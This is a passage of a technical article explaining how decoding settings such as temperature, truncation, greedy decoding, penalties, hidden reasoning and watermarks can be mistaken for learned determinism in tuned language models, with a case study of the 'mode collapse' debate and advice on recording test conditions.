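# Telling decoding effects from learned dispositions in claims that a language model is deterministic

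## What the trained weights fix and what the decoder adds

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A separate procedure, the decoder, uses these probabilities to pick one piece and appends it to the text. The network then computes new probabilities for the longer text. Chatbots and coding assistants write their answers by repeating these steps. Training sets the network's weights. The decoder has its own settings, which whoever runs the model can often change without touching the weights.

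Claims about how language models behave often confuse the effects of training with those of the decoder. People say that fine-tuned models (those that a developer has trained further to follow instructions or to satisfy human raters) are deterministic, or that they dislike randomness. Their evidence is usually a batch of generated text. For example, someone asks a chatbot for a random number twenty times, and most of the replies contain the same number. The replies alone don't show whether training concentrated the probabilities on that number, or whether the probabilities were fairly even and the decoder discarded the less likely numbers before picking.

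### From text to a next-token distribution

The pieces of text are tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, whose size Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. For each token *v* the network outputs a raw score, the logit *z*<sub>v</sub>. Logits can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

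$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes every term positive, then divides by the sum so that the terms total one. Only the differences between logits matter, because a constant added to all of them cancels. The output is the next-token distribution, which is the probability the weights assign to each possible next token given the text so far.

Nothing random happens before decoding because, as Aboulalaâ points out, the weights and the preceding text fix the logits. Every language model is deterministic in that narrow sense, whether or not anyone has fine-tuned it, so calling a model deterministic in this sense is uninformative. The important property is how widely the model's probabilities are spread across possible next tokens.

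Suppose that after some text only four tokens are in play, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. (A real model leaves a little probability on every token in the vocabulary.) Entropy measures the spread:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

The entropy here is 1.65 bits. It would be 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens, if all four were equally likely, and zero if one token had all the probability.

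### How the decoder picks a token

*Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) describes language models as "not inherently generative"; a decoder has to choose each token. Aboulalaâ splits this choice into two steps. The decoder first transforms the model's probability distribution, or leaves it unchanged, and then draws one token at random from the result. He compares the draw to throwing a dart blindly at a line of length one, cut into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. The throw itself uses no information about language. Most familiar decoder settings change the lengths of the pieces.

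Temperature, written *T*, divides all the logits before the softmax:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}} = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove the second equality in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. It lets an outsider compute the effect of temperature from probabilities alone. At *T* = 0.5 the exponent is 2. The squares of the four probabilities are 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, and dividing each by their sum, 0.365, gives about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. At *T* = 2, taking square roots and dividing by their sum gives about 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens. All the probability moves to the top token as temperature approaches zero, provided there is no tie, and the tokens become equally likely as it grows without limit.

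Two other settings exclude the less likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.9 in the example, A and B reach only 0.80, C brings the total to 0.95, and D drops out. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that top-p keeps fewer tokens where the distribution is sharp and more where it is flat, while top-k always keeps the same number.

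Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token instead of sampling one. Users often encounter it as "temperature zero". In the example, it returns A every time.

The table below compares the rules. Its last column gives the total variation distance between each rule's distribution and the model's own, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no overlap.

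| Rule | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) | Distance from the model's own distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1, nothing cut | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.65 | 0 |
| *T* = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.17 | 0.18 |
| *T* = 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 1.89 | 0.13 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.05 |
| Top-k, *k* = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
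| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The same top-p value can also remove two tokens, one or none, depending on the temperature, because decoders conventionally apply temperature before top-p. At *T* = 0.5, A and B have a combined probability of 0.93, so a top-p of 0.9 removes both C and D. At *T* = 2, the first three tokens reach only 0.88, so top-p keeps D.

Lowering the temperature can make whole texts less predictable, even though Mattei and Loureiro show that it never raises the entropy of a single token. This can happen because the decoder applies temperature one token at a time. In their toy model, the first token is almost an even choice, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. If the more likely token is chosen, the next is again almost an even choice, while after the other token the next is 99% certain. Lowering the temperature makes the more likely first token more common, and over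 part of the range this raises the entropy of the two-token text. The increase is only a few hundredths of a bit, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much the effect matters in real models.

### Identical text from very different weights

If two models rank the same token first at every step, greedy decoding produces the same text from both, even if one model gives that token 35% of the probability and the other gives it 99%. Only the second model has a sharply concentrated distribution. The central error in this subject is treating greedy text as evidence that the trained weights produce such a distribution.

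Repeating the question under greedy decoding does not help distinguish the two models, because a given prompt, model and output length always lead to the same output (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). A hundred identical answers therefore provide no more evidence than one. Sampling from the models' unmodified distributions quickly distinguishes them. A model that gives each greedy token a probability of 0.99 will reproduce a ten-token greedy answer about 90% of the time (0.99<sup>10</sup>), while one that gives each token a probability of 0.35 will do so about once in 36,000 samples (0.35<sup>10</sup>).

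The table's last column shows the distance between greedy decoding and the model's own distribution, which always equals one minus the top token's probability. This distance is 0.01 for the concentrated model and 0.65 for the spread-out one. Greedy decoding therefore distorts the distribution most where the weights are least deterministic, which makes it a particularly bad way to test whether the weights themselves are deterministic.

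Greedy decoding is widely used, according to the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), which gives Google's report on its Gemini models as an example and mentions that the method can get stuck in repetition. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that evaluations based on greedy answers gave inaccurate estimates of what models could produce, because one answer per question leaves out the rest of the distribution. Some researchers check whether greedy decoding has affected their results. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), a study of how models interpret phrases such as "probably", bases its main results mostly on greedy answers, but repeats the analysis at temperature one and with the token probabilities themselves to make sure that greedy decoding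 had not produced the pattern. Where a provider shows token probabilities, using them is a good way to check, and it takes less computation than drawing hundreds of samples.

### A coin with two ways to fail

In *Heads or Tails*, Simmons (2025) asks when a language model counts as simulating a fair coin. He treats the model as a probability distribution over next tokens and a sampling function that takes this distribution and a random number and returns a token. The user sends one of three prompts with equal probability ("flip a coin", "toss a coin" or "simulate a coin") and reads the reply as "Heads" or "Tails".

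In Simmons's first case, the weights are nearly right, assigning 0.51 to "Heads" and 0.49 to "Tails" after every prompt. Greedy decoding still answers "Heads" every time, so the total variation distance from a fair coin is 0.500 in every run. With the same weights, top-2 sampling, which draws from the two most likely tokens in proportion to their probabilities, reduces the distance to about 0.011. This is close to the 0.01 expected from a 51-to-49 coin, which shows that greedy decoding caused the failure.

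His other case keeps top-2 sampling, but the weights wrongly put 0.9 on "Heads" and 0.1 on "Tails". The simulation now fails, with a distance of 0.4, even though the sampler works correctly. A higher temperature helps a little (at *T* = 2 the split becomes 0.75 to 0.25), but temperature preserves order, so no finite temperature makes this coin fair. Greedy decoding would give a distance of 0.5, the same as for the nearly fair weights, so a tester who looked only at greedy output could not tell a nearly fair coin from a badly loaded one.

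Simmons stipulates these probabilities, so they illustrate the logic and are not evidence about any particular chatbot. He also describes a problem that testers do encounter. If the model answers "H" and "T" with equal probability but the tester counts only the full words, the simulation fails because of the counting, not the weights or the sampler. Counting the short forms as well fixes this.

Milder settings distort less than greedy decoding does. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) measured this on sentence openings in which the noun after a verb could be its object or the start of a new clause. With unmodified sampling, the new-clause reading had an average probability of 0.19 in one set of results and 0.27 in another. Either a top-p of 0.9 or a temperature of 0.9 lowered those figures to 0.18 and 0.24. The decoder slightly strengthened a preference for the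 object reading that was already in the weights, so data from a mildly truncated sampler may still be useful.

### Why plain sampling fits a base model, and is a choice for a tuned one

Plain sampling means sampling at temperature one, with no truncation or penalties, so that each token is drawn from the model's own distribution. There is good reason to treat it as the reference for a base model, which is trained only to predict text.

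Pretraining adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens in a large body of text as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log *p* over those tokens. If our four tokens followed some context 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time in the training text, a model that reproduced those frequencies would have an average loss of 1.65 bits per token, which is the entropy of the distribution and the lowest loss possible. A model that put 0.99 on A and shared the rest equally would have an average loss of about 4.1 bits, because it would give very low probabilities to B, C and D, which together occur half the time. Pretraining thus pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text. Aboulalaâ remarks that if a continuation is right in 45% of such contexts, then writing it 45% of the time is right. He also shows that plain sampling is the only one of the usual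 decoding rules that draws whole texts with exactly the probabilities the fitted model gives them.

Plain sampling is still not necessarily the best way to write, because there are many very unlikely tokens and their probabilities add up. If implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, an illustrative figure from Aboulalaâ, a 500-token text is almost certain to contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. He therefore interprets truncation as a correction for errors in the tail of the fitted distribution. That correction is a reason to truncate when the goal is a good paragraph, but a reason not to when studying what the weights contain.

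A tuned model is a base model that a developer has trained further, on instructions, human preferences or rewards. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, shows how different the behaviour can be. He gave arithmetic problems to three models with the instruction to output only the final number. Qwen2.5-3B, a tuned model, complied every time, and the base model OLMoE-7B practically never did. (They are different models, so tuning need not explain the whole gap.)

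Further training often has a different target from pretraining. In a standard formulation, the developer maximises the expected reward *r* of an answer *y* minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from a reference model. The best solution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model's distribution over answers. This is still a probability distribution, and plain sampling still draws from it exactly. But its probabilities no longer stand for how often people write something. They mix frequency with reward, and Aboulalaâ notes that such training also harms calibration, the match between probabilities and how often the model is right. The argument that made plain sampling the natural reading of a base model has therefore lost its main premise.

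Developers may also intend the finished product to run with particular settings. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, reports a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, according to Aboulalaâ. In the four-token example, those settings would raise A from 0.50 to about 0.64 and remove D. One can fairly argue that the tuned model "as it behaves" is the model under those settings. Plain sampling has the clear advantage of adding nothing to what the weights contain. That seems decisive for a claim about training, but plain sampling is still a choice, and testers should say they have made it.

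Some providers limit which decoding settings users can change. Amazon's cloud service accepts temperatures only between 0 and 1 for Anthropic's Claude models, according to AWS's *Request and Response* page, so users there can sharpen the distribution but not flatten it. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing that a temperature of 0.1 was rejected and only the default of 1 was allowed. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Even with the temperature fixed at 1, a provider could still truncate the distribution, so the fixed setting doesn't prove that the model uses plain sampling.

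### Learned dispositions and decoding regimes

A decoding regime is the full set of rules that turn next-token distributions into text: temperature, truncation, any penalties on repeated tokens, and whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A learned disposition is a regularity in the model's distributions that comes from training and that one can state without referring to a particular sampler setting. The term does not imply that the model has wants or feelings. A regime can change while every disposition stays the same. For example, Anthropic's *Release Notes* record that in May 2025 the company lowered the default top-p in its programming interface from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, which made the rarest tokens unavailable to anyone who used the default. The claim "This chatbot always says heads" describes the weights and the regime together, whereas "After these three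 prompts the weights put 0.9 on heads" describes only the weights. That regularity is a learned disposition if training produced it.

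## Stating the claim and recording how the text was sampled

The claim that tuned models are deterministic became well known through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture by a researcher who writes as janus. The post compares two models that OpenAI offered at the time: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Janus wrote that the tuned model was "a lot more deterministic" and called this mode collapse, meaning that a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers or patterns.

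When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that the question has no single answer. "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same template. The samples were taken at temperature 1, so a low temperature cannot explain these replies. The interface also showed each token's probability, which was often above 99%. At 99% per token, a 60-token reply would come out word for word the same about 55% of the time.

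janus also asked for a story in the clipped, line-by-line style of the message board 4chan, told by a lawyer working for LaMDA, a Google chatbot. The narrator kept walking out just as the story was getting started, and restarting from a slightly later line led to essentially the same ending. The training examples probably contained few stories like this one, so janus doubted that the model was repeating an ending it had memorised.

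The best-known example is a prompt that asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and ended where the number would go. The base model's distribution was fairly even, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Across other prompts, its most likely number, usually 97, 33 or 42, had a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. When the prompt described a fair die, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. But when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter session, its distribution was fairly even, more so than the base model's. So the post that popularised the claim contained a counterexample to the claim's strongest version, that the tuned model cannot produce random numbers.

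The evidence is a set of screenshots from prompts that janus picked. It includes no count of how often the effect appears across prompts in general, and janus also shows prompts on which text-davinci-002 gave varied replies. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little. When janus edited replies midway, the model mostly returned to the same ending, though those continuations used temperature zero.

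The post originally named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the cause. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and further training rewards the kinds of answer they prefer. janus later heard from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 this way, and added a correction at the top of the post. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method, which it later described as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given the top score. Earlier models wrote those outputs, and if some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned the same tendencies.

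The correction retracts the stated cause but keeps the observations. janus admits that the model's unusual confidence had made RLHF seem the likely explanation, so the behaviour was being used as evidence for the theory meant to explain it. A tester can avoid this by first describing what the model does and then arguing separately about the training method.

### Five claims in one sentence

"The model is deterministic" can mean at least five things. The table names each one and lists a decoding setting that could produce it artificially and a measurement that would show it.

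| Claim | What it asserts | Setting that could fake it | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Repeated runs of one prompt give the same text | Greedy decoding, or a fixed seed | Share of identical pairs among plain samples |
| Sharpness | Next-token distributions put nearly all their probability on one token | Low temperature or truncation, if the tester infers probabilities from samples | Entropy at each position, from token probabilities at temperature one |
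| One meaning | Answers vary in wording and agree in content | A top-p that removes the minority answer | Entropy over groups of plain samples that mean the same |
| Inability | The model cannot produce random outcomes at the requested frequencies | Greedy decoding or low temperature | Total variation distance from the requested distribution, over many prompts |
| Aversion | Given a free choice, the model picks a predictable option over a random one | Greedy decoding or low temperature, which magnifies a slight lean | How often it picks the random option at temperature one, with order and wording varied |

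A seed is a number that determines the sampler's sequence of random draws, so twenty runs with the same seed will be nearly identical.

Two runs can produce different long replies even when the distribution at each token is sharp, because entropy adds up along a text. A 200-token reply that averages only 0.1 bits per token has 20 bits in total, as much as a choice among about a million equally likely texts, so two runs will seldom match. One-word replies can match more often even when the distribution is far from sharp. In the four-token example from earlier (0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05), two plain samples agree 36.5% of the time, which is the sum of the squared probabilities.

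Truncation can make a model's replies agree in meaning even when the model gives some probability to a different answer. Suppose that, without truncation, a model opens its reply to a yes-or-no question with "No" 92% of the time and "Yes" 8% of the time. A top-p of 0.9 keeps only "No", so "Yes" never appears. A good model's replies should also agree in meaning when a question has one right answer, so the claim is only interesting for questions with several reasonable answers.

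A claim that a model can't do something needs evidence from many prompts, since a model that fails on one may succeed on another, as text-davinci-002 did with the imitation Python session. Failure on a single prompt supports only a claim about that prompt.

To support a claim that a model is averse to randomness, a test has to let the model choose between a random option and a non-random one. Uneven coin flips don't show whether the model would avoid flipping coins if it had an alternative. Suppose a model can settle a tie by a fixed rule or by a coin toss, and its weights give the fixed rule a probability of 55%. At a temperature of 0.5 that probability rises to 60%, and under greedy decoding it becomes 100%. Someone who saw only greedy replies would report that the model always refuses to toss the coin.

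Penalties can create false patterns as well. A frequency penalty lowers a token's logit each time the token appears. A tester might ask for a long series of coin flips in one reply with a penalty of 0.5. After three heads and one tail, the logit for heads has fallen by 1.5 and the logit for tails by 0.5. If each side would otherwise have a probability of 50%, tails now has 73%. The series alternates more than a fair coin would, and a reader might conclude that the model has learned to avoid streaks.

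A testable claim names the prompts, the decoding regime, the model version and a quantity, as in "On these ten prompts, under plain sampling, this version answers 97 in at least 30% of replies, and its base model does so in at most 3%." Anyone with access to both models can check this claim, and readers can still disagree about whether 30% counts as "deterministic".

### How much the regime changes a benchmark score

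The decoder also changes scores on ordinary benchmarks, often by a lot. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven tuned models in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, using greedy decoding and sampling with temperature and top-p both set to 1. They drew 16 samples per question on four benchmarks of instruction-following and general knowledge, 32 on MMLU-Redux (exam-style multiple choice), and 128 on both GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (164 programming problems). The table shows percentage scores for four of the models, with the sampled scores averaged over the runs.

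| Model | GSM8K greedy | GSM8K sampled | HumanEval greedy | HumanEval sampled | MMLU-Redux greedy | MMLU-Redux sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67.6 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 31.8 | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 85.4 | 81.7 | 64.6 | 49.3 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 83.5 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 48.2 | 64.4 | 61.7 |

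Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 27 points lower on HumanEval with sampling than with greedy decoding. One unlikely token can break a program, so the small errors that plain sampling lets through do more harm in code. Multiple-choice questions leave less room for such errors, and the differences there are small. Greedy decoding scored higher on most benchmarks, but on AlpacaEval, a collection of mostly simple open-ended requests, sampling did slightly better for six of the seven models.

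Switching between greedy decoding and sampling can even reverse a ranking. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B-Instruct narrowly beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct under greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lost to it under sampling (16.1 to 18.4). Song and colleagues found that the greedy and sampling rankings of all the models still agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order) between 0.71 and 0.92 depending on the benchmark.

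Song and colleagues also compared versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that were further trained on human preferences by six different methods. Scores on four benchmarks varied less from run to run after this training, which they read as a sign that such training may reduce output diversity. This is weak support for any of the five claims, because run-to-run variation in a score measures how often questions flip between right and wrong, and a model can be right every time while wording its answers differently. The starting model had also already been tuned, so the comparison does not show what the first round of tuning did.

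If Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to the 1,319 GSM8K questions were right or wrong independently of one another, the standard deviation of its scores across runs could not exceed about 1.4 points (50 divided by the square root of 1,319). The reported standard deviation was 2.5 points. Something seems to have made answers within a run right or wrong together, so token-by-token randomness probably doesn't explain all of the reported spread.

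### What a tester should write down

With differences this large, a report that gives only the model's name and some replies is close to useless. The record should contain:

- The exact model version, the date, and the service that carried the request. Providers change defaults without changing a model's name, and other companies' gateways have defaults of their own.
- The temperature, top-p and top-k actually in force. If the request left one out, the record should give the documented default and say that it is a default.
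- Any presence, frequency or repetition penalty, including zero.
- The seed, or a note that each run had a fresh one.
- The number of samples per prompt, with every reply kept, including refusals and replies that the tester could not classify.
- The full prompt and the template around it. Chat interfaces add markers between turns, and janus found that the imitation Python session worked much less well inside a chat format.
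- Whether the model reasoned before it answered, at what effort setting, and how many tokens it could use.
- If the interface returns token probabilities, whether they come from before or after temperature and truncation.

If twenty plain samples all give the same answer, other answers could still have a combined probability of 14%, because a model that gives other answers 14% of the time would still produce twenty matches about one time in twenty. Getting this upper bound below 1% takes about 300 matching samples.

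Too few samples can also make a true random number generator look biased. Twenty draws can cover at most 20 of the 101 integers from 0 to 100, so the total variation distance between the observed frequencies and an even distribution will be at least 0.80. The tester should compare the measured distance with what a true random generator produces on the same number of draws, or use a smaller range, such as the six faces of a die.

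### Hidden reasoning moves the randomness

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and this changes what the answer's token probabilities mean. For a prompt *x*, a piece of reasoning *r* and an answer *a*, the probability of the answer is an average over everything the model might have written first:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a prompt asks the model to flip a coin. In half of the runs, the reasoning settles on heads, and the model then answers "Heads" with probability 0.99. In the other half, it settles on tails, and the model answers "Tails" with probability 0.99. Within any one run, the answer token looks almost certain, with an entropy of 0.08 bits. Across runs, the answer is a fair coin flip with an entropy of one bit, because the choice is made at random during the reasoning, before the model reaches the answer.

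A tester who reads the probability of the answer token after a single piece of reasoning could therefore call a model deterministic even if its answers were as random as a fair coin flip. Sampling the whole process many times, including the reasoning, and counting the answers avoids this error. Greedy decoding is especially misleading here because it follows only one line of reasoning and hides every other answer the model might have reached.

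Switching reasoning off would simplify the comparison, but this is often impossible. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, reasoning is always on for both models, and the model determines when to reason and for how long. Repeated runs of one prompt can therefore mix short reasoning, long reasoning and none. In Anthropic's tests, asking for a direct answer in the prompt did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above, though it usually worked on the previous version. The default effort also differs between models. It is high for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so identical requests that use the default run at different effort levels on the two models.

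Outsiders often cannot read the reasoning either. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) explain that Claude Haiku 5.5 omits the reasoning from the response unless the user asks for a summary. A summary may show which answer the reasoning reached, but it does not include the tokens or their probabilities, so nobody outside the company can compute the terms of the sum above.

### Defaults, locked settings and recommendations

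In Anthropic's older programming reference, the temperature defaulted to 1.0 and users could lower it. Newer models allow less control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts a temperature or a top-p, but not both, according to Anthropic's migration instructions. By April 2026, users of Claude Opus 4.7 were getting errors for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. One user asked in the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* what to do about applications that had relied on temperature zero. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out all three settings.

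When a service returns an error, the tester at least knows that the setting did not apply. Some services ignore the settings without warning, as OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, does for Claude Sonnet 5. Someone could then ask for temperature zero, receive replies sampled at the default, and publish them as greedy results. A quick check is to send the same open-ended request twenty times at each of two very different temperatures. If the replies vary as much at both temperatures, the setting probably did nothing.

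A request that omits a setting may not get the model developer's default. OpenRouter's *Parameters* page shows that the gateway fills in its own values, such as a temperature of 1.0. Default truncation can also differ between services that offer the same family of models. AWS lists a default top-p of 0.999 for Claude models on its service. Anthropic's own interface used the same value until May 2025, when it changed to 0.99.

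OpenAI appears to fix the temperature for GPT-5, but developers of models with public weights recommend one instead. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, puts the usual range for reasoning models at 0.6 to 1, partly because lower temperatures can cause them to get stuck in loops. Developers recommend 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and 1 for GPT-OSS-20B.

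Arthur also shows how the choice of decoding settings can affect a finding. He gave models 160 short puzzles about the best explanation for an event, and correlated the length of their reasoning with the time people took on the same puzzles. Moving from greedy decoding to the recommended temperature raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. The rise for DeepSeek-R1 was small and not statistically significant. However, the greedy figures come from one run, while the sampled ones average 25 runs (10 for DeepSeek-R1). Averaging reduces noise, which can itself raise a correlation, so the temperature may account for only part of the rise. The averages took between 8 and 19 runs to settle, so a single sampled run is weak evidence.

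Google's cloud service offers presence and frequency penalties and a seed. When the seed is set, the service makes only a "best effort" to repeat a response and does not guarantee deterministic output, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page.

### What outsiders cannot find out

Light truncation by the provider is hard to detect from the replies alone, because removing tokens with a combined probability of 1% changes about one token in a hundred.

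Some older tests are also no longer possible. The random-number prompt in *Mysteries of mode collapse* supplied the start of the answer and stopped just before the number, which isolates a single next-token distribution. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 rejects any request that includes the start of the model's answer. A tester can study whole replies from such a model but cannot hold their opening words fixed.

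Watermarks are a newer complication. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would watermark Claude's text to comply with European rules (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text*, 2026). It would use a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that influences which tokens the model picks. Google has used SynthID on Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. The machine-learning writer Raschka explains that a secret key and the last few tokens determine a seed, which is used to score each candidate token, and the sampler is more likely to pick candidates with good scores. Someone with the key can later detect the resulting pattern.

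Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on the content of replies. That is plausible for ordinary prose, where the preceding tokens keep changing and the watermark's leanings average out. But if a tester asks for a coin flip a thousand times and the last few tokens before the answer are the same in each run, the scores may be the same too, and the watermark could favour one side of the coin throughout. This is an inference from the mechanism, and the implementation may prevent it. A tester without the key cannot easily check, but varying the wording just before the answer is a simple precaution.

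The watermark can also confound a temperature comparison. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that on several older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, text may not reliably carry the watermark when the user changes temperature, top-p or top-k. A tester who lowers the temperature on these models may therefore also switch off the watermark. In November 2026, Anthropic extended the watermark to three models already in use, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The record needs the date because replies from the same named model before and after that change were produced under different conditions.

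### Different text at temperature zero

In principle, greedy decoding gives the same text every time, but hosted models often produce different text across runs. Anthropic warned in its older reference that even a temperature of 0.0 would not make results fully deterministic.

The cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. The forum thread *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup>, which leaves 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adding 0.1 leaves 0.1. Many people assumed that the order varied between runs because processors working in parallel finished unpredictably.

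The thread takes its title from a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, which argues that this is not the main problem. Willison (2025), a programmer who quotes the post at length, found the argument convincing. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds up the numbers for each request. According to the post, the main reason for the variation is that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies", so a user's reply can depend on how busy the server was.

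*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, a company that sells code-editing software, relays the measurement that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different texts. When the processing was changed to give the same result whatever the batch size, all the runs matched, with about 34% overhead. This is good evidence that the dependence on batch size caused the differences, since removing it eliminated them.

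Rounding differences cause this variation, not the sampler's settings or a learned disposition. The differences are tiny, so they can change a greedy choice only where two tokens are nearly tied. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.400 and 0.399, their logits differ by 0.0025, and a small error can reverse their order. At 0.99 and 0.01, the logits differ by 4.6, and rounding error is too small to reverse them. One reversed token can change the rest of the output, because the model computes every later token from a different text. Eighty different texts may therefore result from a handful of near-ties, and they are little evidence of how widely the model spreads its probabilities elsewhere.

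A tester who needs exact repeats can run a model with public weights on a private machine with the batch size fixed. If that is impossible, the tester can estimate this background variation by repeating one greedy request a few dozen times, then compare it with the main results.

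## Comparing a base model and its tuned version under one sampling rule

Lopsided probabilities in a tuned model don't show that tuning caused them. A base model learns from text in which people favour some numbers and phrases, so the same lean may have been there already. To attribute it to tuning, a tester has to show that the base model lacks the lean, or has less of it, under the same conditions. The comparison has six steps:

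1. Identify the checkpoint (the saved set of weights) from which tuning started.
2. Use plain sampling for both models.
3. Give both models the same prompt, then test the tuned model again in its own chat format.
4. Read the token probabilities directly where the weights are public or the service returns them.
5. Report how much probability goes to invalid answers, such as words where the prompt asked for a number.
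6. Repeat with several prompts and, when sampling, with more than one seed.

### A comparison with the wrong base

janus's post for Conjecture drew a reply from the same company in 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. It added a third model, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. On janus's random-number prompt, text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97. The model that did, text-davinci-002, was the one OpenAI had trained without RLHF.

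The reply also compared the models' entropy on four random-number prompts: two of janus's, plus an imitation Python session and an imitation command line. The base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. On a fifth prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random", it had the lowest. But text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer that prompt with a number from 0 to 100, so its entropy there can't be compared with the other models'.

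Even the valid entropies were uncertain, because OpenAI's interface returned only the most likely tokens. If it shows five numbers with 12% each, the other 40% could be concentrated on a few more numbers or spread over the remaining 96, so the entropy could be anywhere from 3.1 to 5.0 bits. The reply marks the upper limit in its graphs, which is the right way to handle missing probabilities.

The larger problem was that the first version of the reply used davinci as the base model, while commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built both tuned models on code-davinci-002. After switching, the researchers found most of their observations unchanged, but there no longer seemed to be a prompt on which the base model's entropy was by far the lowest. janus had also used davinci, so the contrast between davinci's fairly even numbers and the tuned model's preference for 97 mixes the effect of tuning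 with that of a different pretrained model. Soon afterwards, a commenter noted that OpenAI was withdrawing code-davinci-002, which left outsiders unable to run the correct comparison.

The researchers also tried the story about the LaMDA lawyer on davinci. In six of ten continuations the narrator left, as in janus's samples, and three others fell into repetition. This suggests that the ending was not peculiar to the tuned model, but the temperature was 0.3, which would exaggerate any tendency towards it.

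The reply calls its conclusions "confident but not certain", accepts that text-davinci-002 does collapse on two of the prompts, and notes that nobody can test every prompt. A later addition acknowledges that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 shows lower entropy and worse calibration after RLHF. The writer Gwern objected in the comments that token entropy can miss sameness across whole responses. One model that doesn't collapse refutes the claim that RLHF always causes collapse onto a favourite number, but it doesn't show that RLHF has no such tendency.

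### Matching the sampler and the prompt

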